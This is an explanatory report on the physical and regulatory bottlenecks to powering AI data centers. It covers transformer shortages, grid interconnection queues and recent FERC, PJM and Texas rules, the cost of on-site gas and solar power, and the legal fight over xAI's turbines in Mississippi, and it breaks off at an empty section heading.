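Hitachi Energy is the largest maker of power transformers. Its main competitors include Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, and the South Korean firms HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung and LS Electric. Eaton, Schneider Electric, ABB and Siemens are among the largest makers of medium-voltage switchgear, and Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova make much of the high-voltage switchgear.

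The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers and 50 percent of its distribution transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Mexico supplies 34 percent of transformer imports by value. Rystad finds that Mexico, China, South Korea and Europe together supplied 70 percent of US imports of units above 100 MVA in 2025.

Rystad counts over 260 manufacturers worldwide, with about 400 plants that together could make 4,700 GVA of power transformers a year (one GVA is 1,000 MVA). The 99 AI sites on Epoch AI's November list, with 20.4 GW of facility power, need about 21.5 GVA of substation transformers, or less than half a percent of that annual capacity. Even with the smaller transformers beside the buildings, the largest AI sites need only a small share of world output. However, much of that output comes from countries or firms from which US buyers rarely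 order.

### New factories

Transformer makers are expanding, and Rystad expects the United States to account for over a third of the capacity added worldwide through 2028. The table lists US projects that Reuters and POWER describe, along with a Mississippi plant that Hitachi Energy announced in September 2026. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) covers that plant's products, and *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) gives its cost and opening date.

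| Maker and place | Main product | Investment | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | Large power transformers | $150 million at first, since increased | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers for sites and local grids | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Alamo, Tennessee | Transformer components | $106 million | Mid-2027 |
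| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | Transformers of 10 to 160 MVA, up to 230 kilovolts | $528 million | 2029 |

Manufacturers are also expanding existing plants. HD Hyundai Electric planned to raise its US output by 30 percent by 2026, and Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to increase production at its Georgia plant by 70 percent. Expanding a plant is quicker than building a new one because the trained workforce is already there.

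A buyer who orders in December 2026 and waits 128 weeks will take delivery around May 2029. Most of the plants in the table are due to open before then, so the actual wait could be shorter than quoted. If the plant with 246 units on order ships 100 in the first year and 150 a year after that, it will clear the backlog in 103 weeks.

Forecasters disagree about how soon the transformer shortage will ease. In May 2026, Rystad thought peak lead times could ease within 12 months. An engineer at Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that expanding production was unlikely to end the US imbalance between supply and demand within five years, because demand shows no sign of slowing. Both could be right, since waits can shorten for years and still be longer than in 2021. Rystad expects world capacity to grow by a little over 10 percent by 2028, which is modest given that US demand for substation transformers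 has more than doubled since 2019.

### Whether there is a shortage

A shortage occurs when buyers want more at the going price than sellers supply in a given period. Long lead times can occur without a shortage, and vice versa. A utility that plans to replace an old transformer in 2029 can order it in 2026 and receive it on time. The order is in the backlog for three years, but the utility always has the transformers it needs.

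When a transformer manufacturer turns a customer away, that demand never enters its backlog or lengthens its lead time. In 2024, HD Hyundai Electric had already sold its output through 2026 and was choosing which bids to enter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'20 to 40 Billion Won per Unit' but Can't Buy*.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that US supply in 2025 would fall 30 percent short of demand for power transformers and 10 percent short for distribution transformers. The 30 percent figure is hard to reconcile with lead times. With a shortfall that large, makers deliver 70 units for every 100 that buyers want. If buyers ordered the other 30 anyway, the backlog would grow by 30/70 of a year's output, adding about 22 weeks to lead times each year. Yet Wood Mackenzie's survey found that lead times fell ten weeks in the second quarter of 2025, and later figures are roughly flat. Either many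 buyers postponed or dropped their orders, or the true gap was smaller than 30 percent.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker who owns the firm Bolt Electrical, goes further. “There is not a shortage,” he told POWER. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He adds 12 to 15 percent to the factory's price and says the total is still well below what the largest makers charge. He blames procurement, saying that utilities buy from lists of approved vendors and that unfamiliar factories cannot reach anyone with the authority to add them. He also accuses the industry of exaggerating material shortages to raise prices.

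Tarver profits when buyers believe his claim, which POWER notes is hard to check. His delivery time also leaves out the design stage. But it is close to what a factory without a queue needs, and other evidence suggests that such factories exist. The Chinese maker JSHP has reportedly taken a year to deliver very large 765-kilovolt units to the United States, while some European and American factories quote three to six years. Rystad sees spare capacity in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. Turkey's Astor Enerji has contracts to ship $769 million of power transformers to four US companies between 2026 and 2028.

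Utilities have reasons to be careful. A transformer should last for decades, its failure can black out a city, and a cheap unit with high energy losses may cost more over its life. New US restrictions on foreign grid equipment also rule out some suppliers, and Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market*, expects the restrictions to deepen the shortage. If every buyer turned to less familiar factories, as Tarver's customers do, those factories would soon have queues too.

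The evidence suggests that the transformer shortage comes more from limited production slots at the manufacturers US utilities already trust than from a worldwide lack of factories. This matters for AI data centers because developers who own their substations can often choose suppliers that the local utility would not.

### The Johns Hopkins forecast

Yao and Dvorkin (2026) of Johns Hopkins University give the most detailed forecast of a US shortage in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They examine whether the country will have enough raw material to make the transformers, converters, inverters and uninterruptible power supplies it needs through 2030. They use materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity because manufacturers keep most factory data private.

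They start with demand. Each gigawatt of new generation requires 5.67 GVA of transformers in the model: 1.1 GVA at the power plant, 2.25 on the transmission grid and 2.32 on local grids. Each gigawatt of data center load requires another 1.25 GVA of the data center's own transformers. To these the researchers add replacements for old equipment. The chance that a unit has failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β]

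where α sets the typical lifetime and β sets how closely failures cluster around it. For transformers, their optimistic values imply that half of all units last more than about 46 years, and their pessimistic values about 39 years.

The next step converts equipment into materials. Yao and Dvorkin compiled lists of what goes into each product and divided by its capacity, which gives tons per GVA:

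| Equipment | Steel | Copper | Aluminum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional transformers | 1,030 | 66 | 16 |
| Data center transformers | 446 | 280 | 130 |
| Data center uninterruptible power supplies | 442 | 70 | 86 |
| Solar inverters | 2,640 | 370 | 30 |
| Electric vehicle chargers | 353 | 307 | 265 |

To estimate supply, they trace the flow of ten materials into electrical manufacturing through a global database of trade and production. The database has no separate category for grid equipment, so they assign it 4.6 percent of the broader electrical-machinery sector, based on US manufacturing surveys. For each material m, the equipment built in a year must satisfy

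Σ Bₘₑ × Pₑ ≤ Aₘ

Bₘₑ is the tons of material m in each GVA of equipment type e, Pₑ is the GVA of that type built, and Aₘ is the tons of material m available. When there isn't enough material for all the equipment, the model first allocates it to as many balanced sets of equipment as possible. Any remainder goes to grid transformers, then to power generation equipment, and finally to equipment for data centers and vehicle chargers.

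The model finds no shortage in 2025 or 2026. Copper runs out first, in 2027, and steel and nickel are nearly exhausted by 2030. The gaps in 2030 are as follows:

| Scenario | Gap for all equipment | Gap for grid transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate growth | 16.0% | None |
| High growth | 28.5% | 14.5% |
| High growth with trade disruption | 36.2% | 25.0% |
| High growth with flexible transformer ratings | 22.3% | 5.0% |

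In the high-growth scenario, US electricity demand rises 2.8 percent a year, and developers finish every data center now under construction or in advanced planning, plus 30 percent of those in early planning. The trade disruption removes 70 percent of the material from countries that the researchers consider less predictable partners. Flexible ratings let operators load a transformer more heavily when temperatures allow, and the researchers assume this cuts the number of new transformers needed by 10 percent. Shorter equipment lifetimes barely change the total gap.

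In the study's high-growth scenario, equipment for data centers and vehicle chargers accounts for 41.6 GVA of the 269.6 GVA shortfall, or 15 percent. News coverage has overstated the role of data centers. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that they could account for up to two-thirds of the shortfall, but 67.1 percent is the share of demand for data center and charger equipment that goes unmet. Data centers also add to the need for grid transformers, but the study does not measure how much of the grid gap comes from them.

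### How far to trust it

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that grid equipment will keep its past share of materials. Yao and Dvorkin test this with the lowest and highest shares from 2012 to 2021, 4.15 and 4.99 percent, which give total gaps of 36.7 and 21.4 percent. A boom in grid equipment could push the share well outside that range. Many industries buy copper, and transformer makers can outbid most of them. Even at $15,000 a ton, the 66 kilograms of copper in each MVA of a conventional transformer would cost about $1,000, or roughly 3 percent of recent European transformer prices. The model does not include prices, so it cannot represent transformer makers outbidding other buyers.

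Electrical steel would be a more believable first limit, since few mills make it. But the model treats all steel as one material, so a surplus of construction steel can hide a shortage of core steel. Recycling would not quickly relieve that shortage, because melting down an old core destroys the alignment of its crystals, as Yao and Dvorkin note.

The supply estimate also covers materials for manufacturing in the United States, but most large transformers are imported with their steel and copper already in them, which probably makes the gap look larger. The published copper figures are also inconsistent. The study puts the copper flowing into grid equipment in 2030 at 9,200 tons. In the high-growth scenario, manufacturers deliver 631.5 GVA of grid transformers that year, which would require about 41,700 tons of copper at 66.1 tons per GVA. Unless the model counts copper that the published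 total leaves out, these transformers would require more than four times the copper available.

Other assumptions make the gap look smaller, because the model has no limits on factories or trained workers. Under moderate growth, total demand doubles from 254 GVA in 2026 to 504 GVA in 2027, and the model meets all but 36 GVA of it, which would require deliveries to rise 84 percent in one year. The lack of factory limits also explains why the model shows no shortage in 2025 and 2026, when real buyers were waiting two and a half years. Yao and Dvorkin say their numbers are indicators for each scenario, not firm forecasts, which is the right way to read the 28.5 and 14.5 percent figures.

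The model's rule for allocating scarce material matters most for AI. It serves data centers last, which protects the grid, but the market has no such rule. Dvorkin told Tuddenham that transformers will go first to whoever can pay the highest premium, and told Trapnell (2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*) that utilities have to outbid well-funded data center developers. If data centers came first, their gap would shrink or disappear and the rest of the grid's would grow. In the study, a GVA of data center transformers uses as much copper as 4.2 GVA of conventional ones.

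Outbidding utilities has limited benefit, however, because a site that draws power from the grid also depends on transformers at the utility's substations and at the power plants that supply it. A developer that takes the next production slot from its own utility may receive its transformers on time and then wait longer for the utility to connect the site.

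## Waiting for a grid connection

A grid-powered data center cannot run until the utility connects it, even if all its transformers are in place. In the busiest regions, getting connected takes longer than getting a transformer. Part of the wait is for infrastructure, such as new lines and enough power plants to meet peak demand. The rest comes from study procedures, the order of the queue, and developers who apply for sites they will never build. Regulators can shorten that part of the wait without new equipment.

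### Two different queues

Companies seeking to draw power from the grid for data centers usually wait in a separate queue from those seeking to connect power plants, but people often quote figures for power plants as if they applied to data centers. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives two figures that mainly describe power plants. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, and developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests filed since 2000.

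The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes two routes for a new load in PJM, whose grid stretches from New Jersey to Chicago and includes Northern Virginia. A customer can request new transmission service, which puts it in the same queue as power plants. Or a utility that already has service can notify PJM of a new load to supply. Data centers normally take the second route, by applying to the local utility.

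The queues still affect each other, because a region with too few power plants cannot safely promise power to more data centers. In June 2026 FERC approved a PJM fast track for power plants of at least 250 MW that can start within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). PJM will consider up to ten requests a year under it for two years. Despite broader reforms, the industry group Advanced Energy United found no evidence so far that grid operators are processing power plant requests faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

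### From request to energizing

A developer starts by telling the utility where the site is, how many megawatts it needs and how quickly its demand will grow. Many utilities also want a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large load. SPP takes another $200,000 if it also has to simulate very fast electrical disturbances.

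Engineers then study the load. They simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site connected, and repeat the simulation with individual lines and transformers out of service, because the grid has to survive the failure of any one of them. Each piece of equipment must stay within its rating:

existing flow + share of the new load it carries × new load ≤ rating

The most the site can draw without upgrades is therefore

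maximum load = min over all equipment of (rating − existing flow) ÷ share

Suppose a line rated at 1,200 MW already carries 900 MW in the worst case and would carry 40 percent of the new site's power. The remaining 300 MW is enough for a 750 MW site. If a nearby substation transformer has room for only 400 MW, the site can draw that much now. Replacing the transformer raises the limit to 750 MW, and anything more requires work on the line too.

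The utility next lists the upgrades and estimates their cost. These may include thicker wires, a new substation or a new line, along with transformers and breakers, which have long lead times. If the developer accepts, it signs a contract that sets the maximum load, the schedule and each side's share of the cost. The developer also provides financial security in case it never uses the power. After construction, crews test the communication links to the grid operator and the equipment that disconnects the site during a fault before they energize the site. The site then usually increases its demand in stages as buildings open.

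### Waits by region

Building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, but work on the grid takes five to ten years, according to Song and colleagues. Their figures below cover the time from planning to connection, including both the developer's preparation and the wait for the utility.

| Region | Years | Treatment of new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 10 | Paused |
| Northern Virginia | 7 | Open, with priority for projects that are ready |
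| London | 7 | Open again after a pause, with priority for projects that are ready |
| Atlanta | 5 | Not covered |
| Dallas | 2.5 | Priority for projects that are ready, under new Texas rules |
| Dublin | No figure, because new projects had stopped | Open again, with a requirement to bring generation |

CSIS also puts the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia at up to seven years. That is much longer than the two and a half years buyers commonly wait for a transformer, so faster transformer deliveries would rarely let a data center there open sooner. In Dallas, the two waits are about equal.

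The Netherlands and Ireland have changed how they choose which users to connect. Since January 2026, Dutch rules have given priority to uses such as housing, hospitals, schools and defense, so a data center can lose its place to a later applicant. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, stopped accepting new data centers for a time. Since December 2025, it has required new data centers of 10 MVA or more to have generation on site or nearby, so they must supply part of their own power at peak hours.

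### How much of the wait is physical

Load studies are the clearest example of administrative delay. Some US grid operators need about nine months for one, but FERC thinks 60 to 90 days should be enough, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. PJM projects that its current process takes two years and wants to cut that to one. Saving that full year would shorten a Virginia developer's wait from seven years to six.

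Most of the remaining time goes to building lines and substations. This involves more than construction, since a new transmission line may need land from hundreds of owners and approval from several authorities. Cost is a smaller obstacle than time. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth in the zone that includes Northern Virginia had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. That is $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or around 3 percent of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a gigawatt of AI data center. An AI company would gladly pay that to open a year earlier, but money alone cannot get the line built that much sooner.

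Generation at peak hours is the other physical limit. PJM forecasts that its peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centers will account for 30 GW of that growth. It has already missed its target for reserve capacity, and planned an emergency purchase of additional supply for the fall of 2026. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM delayed the purchase.

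Data centers can also destabilize the grid by disconnecting from it. On July 22, 2026, a routine transmission line disturbance caused nearly 3.9 GW of data centers to switch to their own generators, the largest such transfer in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). Losing that much demand at once leaves the grid with too much generation and disturbs its voltage and frequency. Some of the study time developers complain about therefore goes to a real engineering problem.

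### How speculative requests swell the queue

Data centers seeking a grid connection in Texas totaled 143.5 GW in October 2025, according to Works in Progress. By June 2026 the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had 438 GW of large loads in its queue, almost 90 percent of them data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The estimate reached 474 GW in August, more than five times the state's record demand, but developers will not build most of this.

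Duplicate requests explain part of the growth. Suppose 20 developers each want one 500 MW site, and five utilities can each study four requests a year. If each developer files one request and the requests are split evenly among the utilities, the queue holds 10 GW and the utilities finish all the studies within a year.

Now suppose each developer files with all five utilities. The queue shows 50 GW, although the developers still want only 10. Each utility has 20 requests and picks four at random, so a given developer has an 80 percent chance of missing out at any one utility. The chance of missing out at all five is

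0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Six or seven developers therefore end the year without a study, while others have two or more and will use only one. The utilities have done as much work as before, but about a third of it is wasted.

Phantom projects also distort the study results for real ones. Suppose a line has room for 1,000 MW and two 500 MW requests are ahead in the queue. When the utility studies a third request, it assumes that the first two will connect, so it may conclude that the third needs a new line. When the first two withdraw, the utility has to repeat the study and may find that the third can use the existing line. Works in Progress reports that a similar restudy raised one wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was operating.

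Small fees do little to discourage developers from taking extra places in grid queues. A month of delay costs a one-gigawatt site hundreds of millions of dollars, so spending $110,000 on another place is worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of helping. Grid operators are instead moving from "first-come, first-served" to "first-ready, first-served", which gives priority to projects that have land, financing and permits. Works in Progress proposes auctioning faster studies, and argues that developers know better than any official how likely their project is to succeed. An auction would also favor the richest AI companies over a factory or a housing development, however useful those might be.

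### The Duke study

Utilities usually study a new site as if it will draw its full load during the most demanding hour of the year. Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University examined what would happen if it didn't have to, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas that cover about 95 percent of US peak demand. For each area, they assumed that the grid could always supply as much as it had at its highest summer and winter peaks. They then added a constant new load and counted how much of it would have to switch off to keep total demand below those peaks:

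curtailment rate = Σ max(0, Dₜ + L − P) ÷ (8,760 × L)

Dₜ is existing demand in hour t, L is the new load, P is the seasonal peak, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The researchers increased L until the curtailment rate, averaged over the years, reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment limit | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some curtailment | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
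| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

The figure of roughly 100 GW that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes comes from the middle row. Most cuts would be partial. A limit of 0.25 percent allows cuts equivalent to turning the new load off entirely for 22 hours a year. Spread over 85 hours, they would average about a quarter of the new load.

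Norris and colleagues make clear that their study is a rough measure of spare generation. It leaves out the limits of individual lines. In the earlier example, the substation transformer would still limit the site to 400 MW at the worst hour, however much spare generation the region had. A flexible site could draw more at other times, but it would have to cut back both at the regional peak and whenever its own part of the grid was full. That could mean many more hours of cutbacks than the table shows.

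It is also optimistic to assume that peak supply is available all year. Utilities shut plants for maintenance in spring and fall because demand is lower then, and new data centers would need some of that capacity. The spare capacity is unevenly spread, too. At the 0.5 percent limit, Norris and colleagues find 10 GW in Texas and 18 GW in PJM, which expects 30 GW of data center growth by 2030. Flexibility could let many sites connect years sooner, but PJM would still need new power plants.

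### Whether AI sites can cut back

Judging by the Carnegie model, developers should accept a little curtailment in return for an earlier connection, even though idle AI chips are expensive. A one-gigawatt site would bring in nearly $24 billion a year at full capacity, so losing 1 percent of its output would cost up to $240 million. A month of delay costs about twice that. With enough batteries or generators, the site could keep computing during curtailment.

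In a small trial in Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 percent for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs that could wait. The cut was close to the average in the first row of the Duke table, but the cluster used less than a megawatt. Google also signed agreements in 2025 with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce some of its machine-learning work when electricity demand is high.

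Training a model is easier to interrupt than answering users' questions, because the computers can save their progress and resume later. But unless SPP instructs otherwise, a large load may change by at most 20 MW a minute, so a gigawatt site would take 50 minutes to shut down completely. The site's operators would need notice of each cut, and batteries to smooth the sudden changes in power use that AI workloads cause.

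SPP has already turned the idea into a regular service. In June 2026 FERC approved its plan to let large loads connect before the necessary upgrades or power plants are ready, provided that SPP can interrupt them when the grid is short of power. A site can use the service for up to seven years and should arrange a firm supply by then. With such a service, a developer facing a seven-year wait like Northern Virginia's could avoid most of the delay by accepting occasional interruptions.

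### The federal rules

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy told FERC to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. It wanted grid operators to study large loads together with power plants and charge each new load for all the grid upgrades it caused. It also argued that FERC had authority over connecting large loads to interstate transmission, a responsibility FERC had historically left to the states.

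On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their current rules or propose better ones, but it did not claim the new authority the administration wanted it to have (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The orders cover loads of at least 50 MW that connect at more than 69 kilovolts. FERC wants shorter studies, stricter tests of whether a project is ready, and disclosure of similar requests elsewhere. Each load's representative would also have to guarantee a minimum payment toward the grid, so that other customers do not pay for lines to a data center that never opens. FERC also told the operators to offer interruptible service while they build upgrades.

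The grid operators filed their proposals on November 16 (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). As of early December, these are still proposals. FERC has left the original rulemaking open, so it could later write rules for areas without a regional operator, including much of the Southeast.

### PJM's rules

PJM's first attempt, a plan released in July, would have let large loads connect without bringing new generation, but required them to cut their demand or switch to backup power in specific, limited circumstances (PJM, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026). Regulators broadly favor curtailing new data centers, but it is difficult to write a curtailment rule that survives legal review.

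Under the November proposal, Fast Energization, PJM would study power plants and large loads together and cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes a quick first screening, after which developers would have to meet stricter financial and readiness requirements or leave the process. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Until then, large loads stay under the existing process, except that FERC has already approved terms for interruptible service to data centers that share a connection with a power plant.

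John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity customers, expects the combined "mega queue" to slow both power plants and data centers (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). His members would face the stricter requirements, but his concern is reasonable because withdrawals by speculative data centers that get through the screening could now force PJM to restudy power plants as well. But studying them together has an advantage, since a new plant beside a new data center may need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

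### Texas's rules

FERC's orders do not apply to ERCOT, whose grid lies almost entirely within Texas. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers with new loads of at least 75 MW to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and be ready to cut their demand in a grid emergency.

In June 2026 state regulators approved a process for studying large loads in groups, starting with Batch Zero. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, expected about 14 GW of its requests to qualify (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). ERCOT delayed the batch in August after Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers that fail to disclose their owners,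 finances, water use and effects on the community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The audit could remove phantom projects, but it also delays developers who are ready to build.

In September the regulators adopted looser connection standards than they had proposed in March. They dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Later deadlines help real projects whose transformers or turbines arrive late, but they also let speculative projects hold their places longer. Without the fee, speculative projects also lose less money if they give up.

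## Substitutes for the grid: on-site power

A builder who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate electricity at the data center instead. On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but it may let the site open sooner. A site that drew 1,000 MW on average and paid 15 cents more per kilowatt-hour than the utility charges would spend about $1.3 billion extra a year. Two or three months of delay would cost about the same in the Carnegie Endowment's model, so a builder who used on-site power to open a year early, then switched to the grid, would save much more than the extra cost of the power.

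### The main options

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. The largest turbines produce several hundred megawatts each, and a combined-cycle plant also uses their hot exhaust to make steam for another turbine, which gets more electricity from the same fuel. Smaller turbines, many of them derived from aircraft engines, burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour, but some fit on a trailer. Piston engines are similar to the engines in ships. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it, so they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. Solar panels need no fuel, but an off-grid site also needs enough batteries to last through nights and cloudy periods.

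The energy costs below come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). The paper leaves piston engines and fuel cells to future work, so neither has a cost calculated on the same basis.

| Option | Typical unit | Main makers | Cost per megawatt-hour | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 200 to 600 MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi | Roughly $100 to $150 | Long queue, pipeline, air permit |
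| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 5 to 100 MW | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Baker Hughes, Solar Turbines | $250 to $300 for a plant of 10 to 20 MW | Fuel use, pipeline, air permit |
| Piston engines | 2 to 20 MW | Caterpillar, Wärtsilä, Jenbacher | Not modeled | Number of units, pipeline, air permit |
| Fuel cells | A few hundred kilowatts | Bloom Energy | Not modeled | Purchase price, pipeline |
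| Solar with batteries | Battery packs of 60 MW | Many, mostly Chinese | $210 to $610, depending on the weather | Land, long cloudy spells |

The purchase price is a smaller obstacle. Utility Dive reported that in October 2025 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, described an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for US gas turbine orders as a practical illustration of the market. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity costs $2.5 billion, about as much as five months of delay would cost.

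### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog, including reserved production slots, has about doubled in a year. GE Vernova (2025) reported 62 GW at the end of September 2025, and GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 GW a year later, with at least 130 GW expected by the end of December. Jaffe (2026) puts Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 GW and Mitsubishi's backlog for large turbines at 35 GW. In the quarter Jaffe covers, GE Vernova shipped 3 GW and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW.

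GE Vernova was aiming to produce 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026. Even at that rate, 122 GW would take about six years to build, compared with two and a half years for a typical US transformer order. Customers who reserve slots for later years inflate the turbine figure somewhat, but *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July the company was already taking reservations for 2031.

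After the turbines arrive, a crew needs about another year to finish the plant. A builder who orders large turbines in December 2026 might therefore wait five or six years for power. The wait for the grid is seven years in Northern Virginia, five in Atlanta and two and a half in Dallas, so large turbines mostly help builders who reserved them earlier.

Production could grow further. The United States added more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS. In October 2025, however, Strazik did not yet think that going beyond 20 GW a year was justified.

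### The speed-to-power study

Newkirk and colleagues compared the cost of four ways to power the same data center at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The data center has 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and a peak load of about 131 MW. The four options are a grid connection, gas turbines with diesel backup, and solar panels with batteries using either alternating or direct current. Each off-grid system has to meet the full load in at least 99 percent of hours. The direct-current version needs no inverters to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current, and it costs 18 percent less on average than the alternating-current one.

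The study's main contribution is to add the value of time to the cost of energy:

adjusted cost per kWh = (capital + operating costs + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The analysis discounts everything by 7 percent a year. The cost of lost computing is the number of GPU-hours missed before the site opens times $2.40, the hourly market rent for an H100. On these assumptions, each extra year of waiting adds roughly 18 cents to the cost of every kilowatt-hour the site ever uses.

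Solar with batteries takes 24 months to build in the model. For gas, the turbines take 36 months to arrive, and 30 percent of the construction work has to wait for them:

36 + 0.3 × 40 = 48 months

A grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region. Ignoring the delay, the grid would usually be the cheapest option. When the researchers include the cost of computing lost during the wait, direct-current solar is cheapest in 85 percent of locations and the grid in the other 15 percent. If builders can finish a gas plant in three years, solar is cheapest in 56 percent, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. Gas does best in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest, and the grid does best in places like East Texas, where power is cheap and the wait is short.

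The cost of solar depends more on a site's darkest few days than on its total sunshine. Newkirk and colleagues compare a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about as much sun over the year. Power costs $210 per megawatt-hour in Colorado and $610 in California, because the California system has to keep running through a much darker five-day stretch.

The weakest assumption is that each idle GPU loses $2.40 an hour, which comes to $175 million a month for 100,000 GPUs. The Carnegie Endowment's model, which treats most of the revenue as postponed rather than lost, gives only $60 million to $78 million a month when scaled to 131 MW, or about $0.80 to $1.10 per GPU-hour. Newkirk and colleagues find that solar and the grid break even at a median of $1.61 per GPU-hour, so with the Carnegie figure, waiting for the grid would be the better choice in most locations.

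The researchers also took their grid waits from the queue for power plants, which they acknowledge may differ from the one for data centers. In Northern Virginia, data centers wait longer than the model's longest wait, which strengthens the case for leaving the grid there. The model also assumes that builders can get land without delay. At a sunny site where panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying 1,000 MW takes at least 4,000 MW of panels. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, those panels would cover 26 square miles, before any allowance for battery losses or bad weather.

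### xAI's turbines

The builders in the most hurry have mostly chosen gas, and for some it has taken much less than four years. xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented generators for its first Memphis data center. For Colossus 2, it assembled a power plant from portable turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line.

The civil rights organization NAACP says in a lawsuit that xAI began installing the turbines in August 2025 and had at least 27 by the following April, with a capacity of at least 495 MW (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). By July 2026, state regulators had counted 69 turbines, and the plant's capacity had reached about 1,775 MW (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). xAI thus added more than a gigawatt in about a year, half the time that Newkirk and colleagues allow for solar.

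xAI had no air permits for the turbines. Mississippi's regulator had told the company that it needed none, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued under the federal Clean Air Act. Its lawyers estimate that the original 27 turbines, half a mile from the nearest homes, could emit over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

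The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused in October. Later that month, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines do not qualify for the mobile-source exemption and that the state's advice does not bind the court. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at the plant (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

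The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, 27 turbines would cost xAI about $100 million a month. But in the Carnegie Endowment's model, opening 495 MW of capacity one month sooner is worth $230 million to $290 million, so fines alone would probably not have deterred the company. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost it far more than the fines.

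### How many spare generators a site needs

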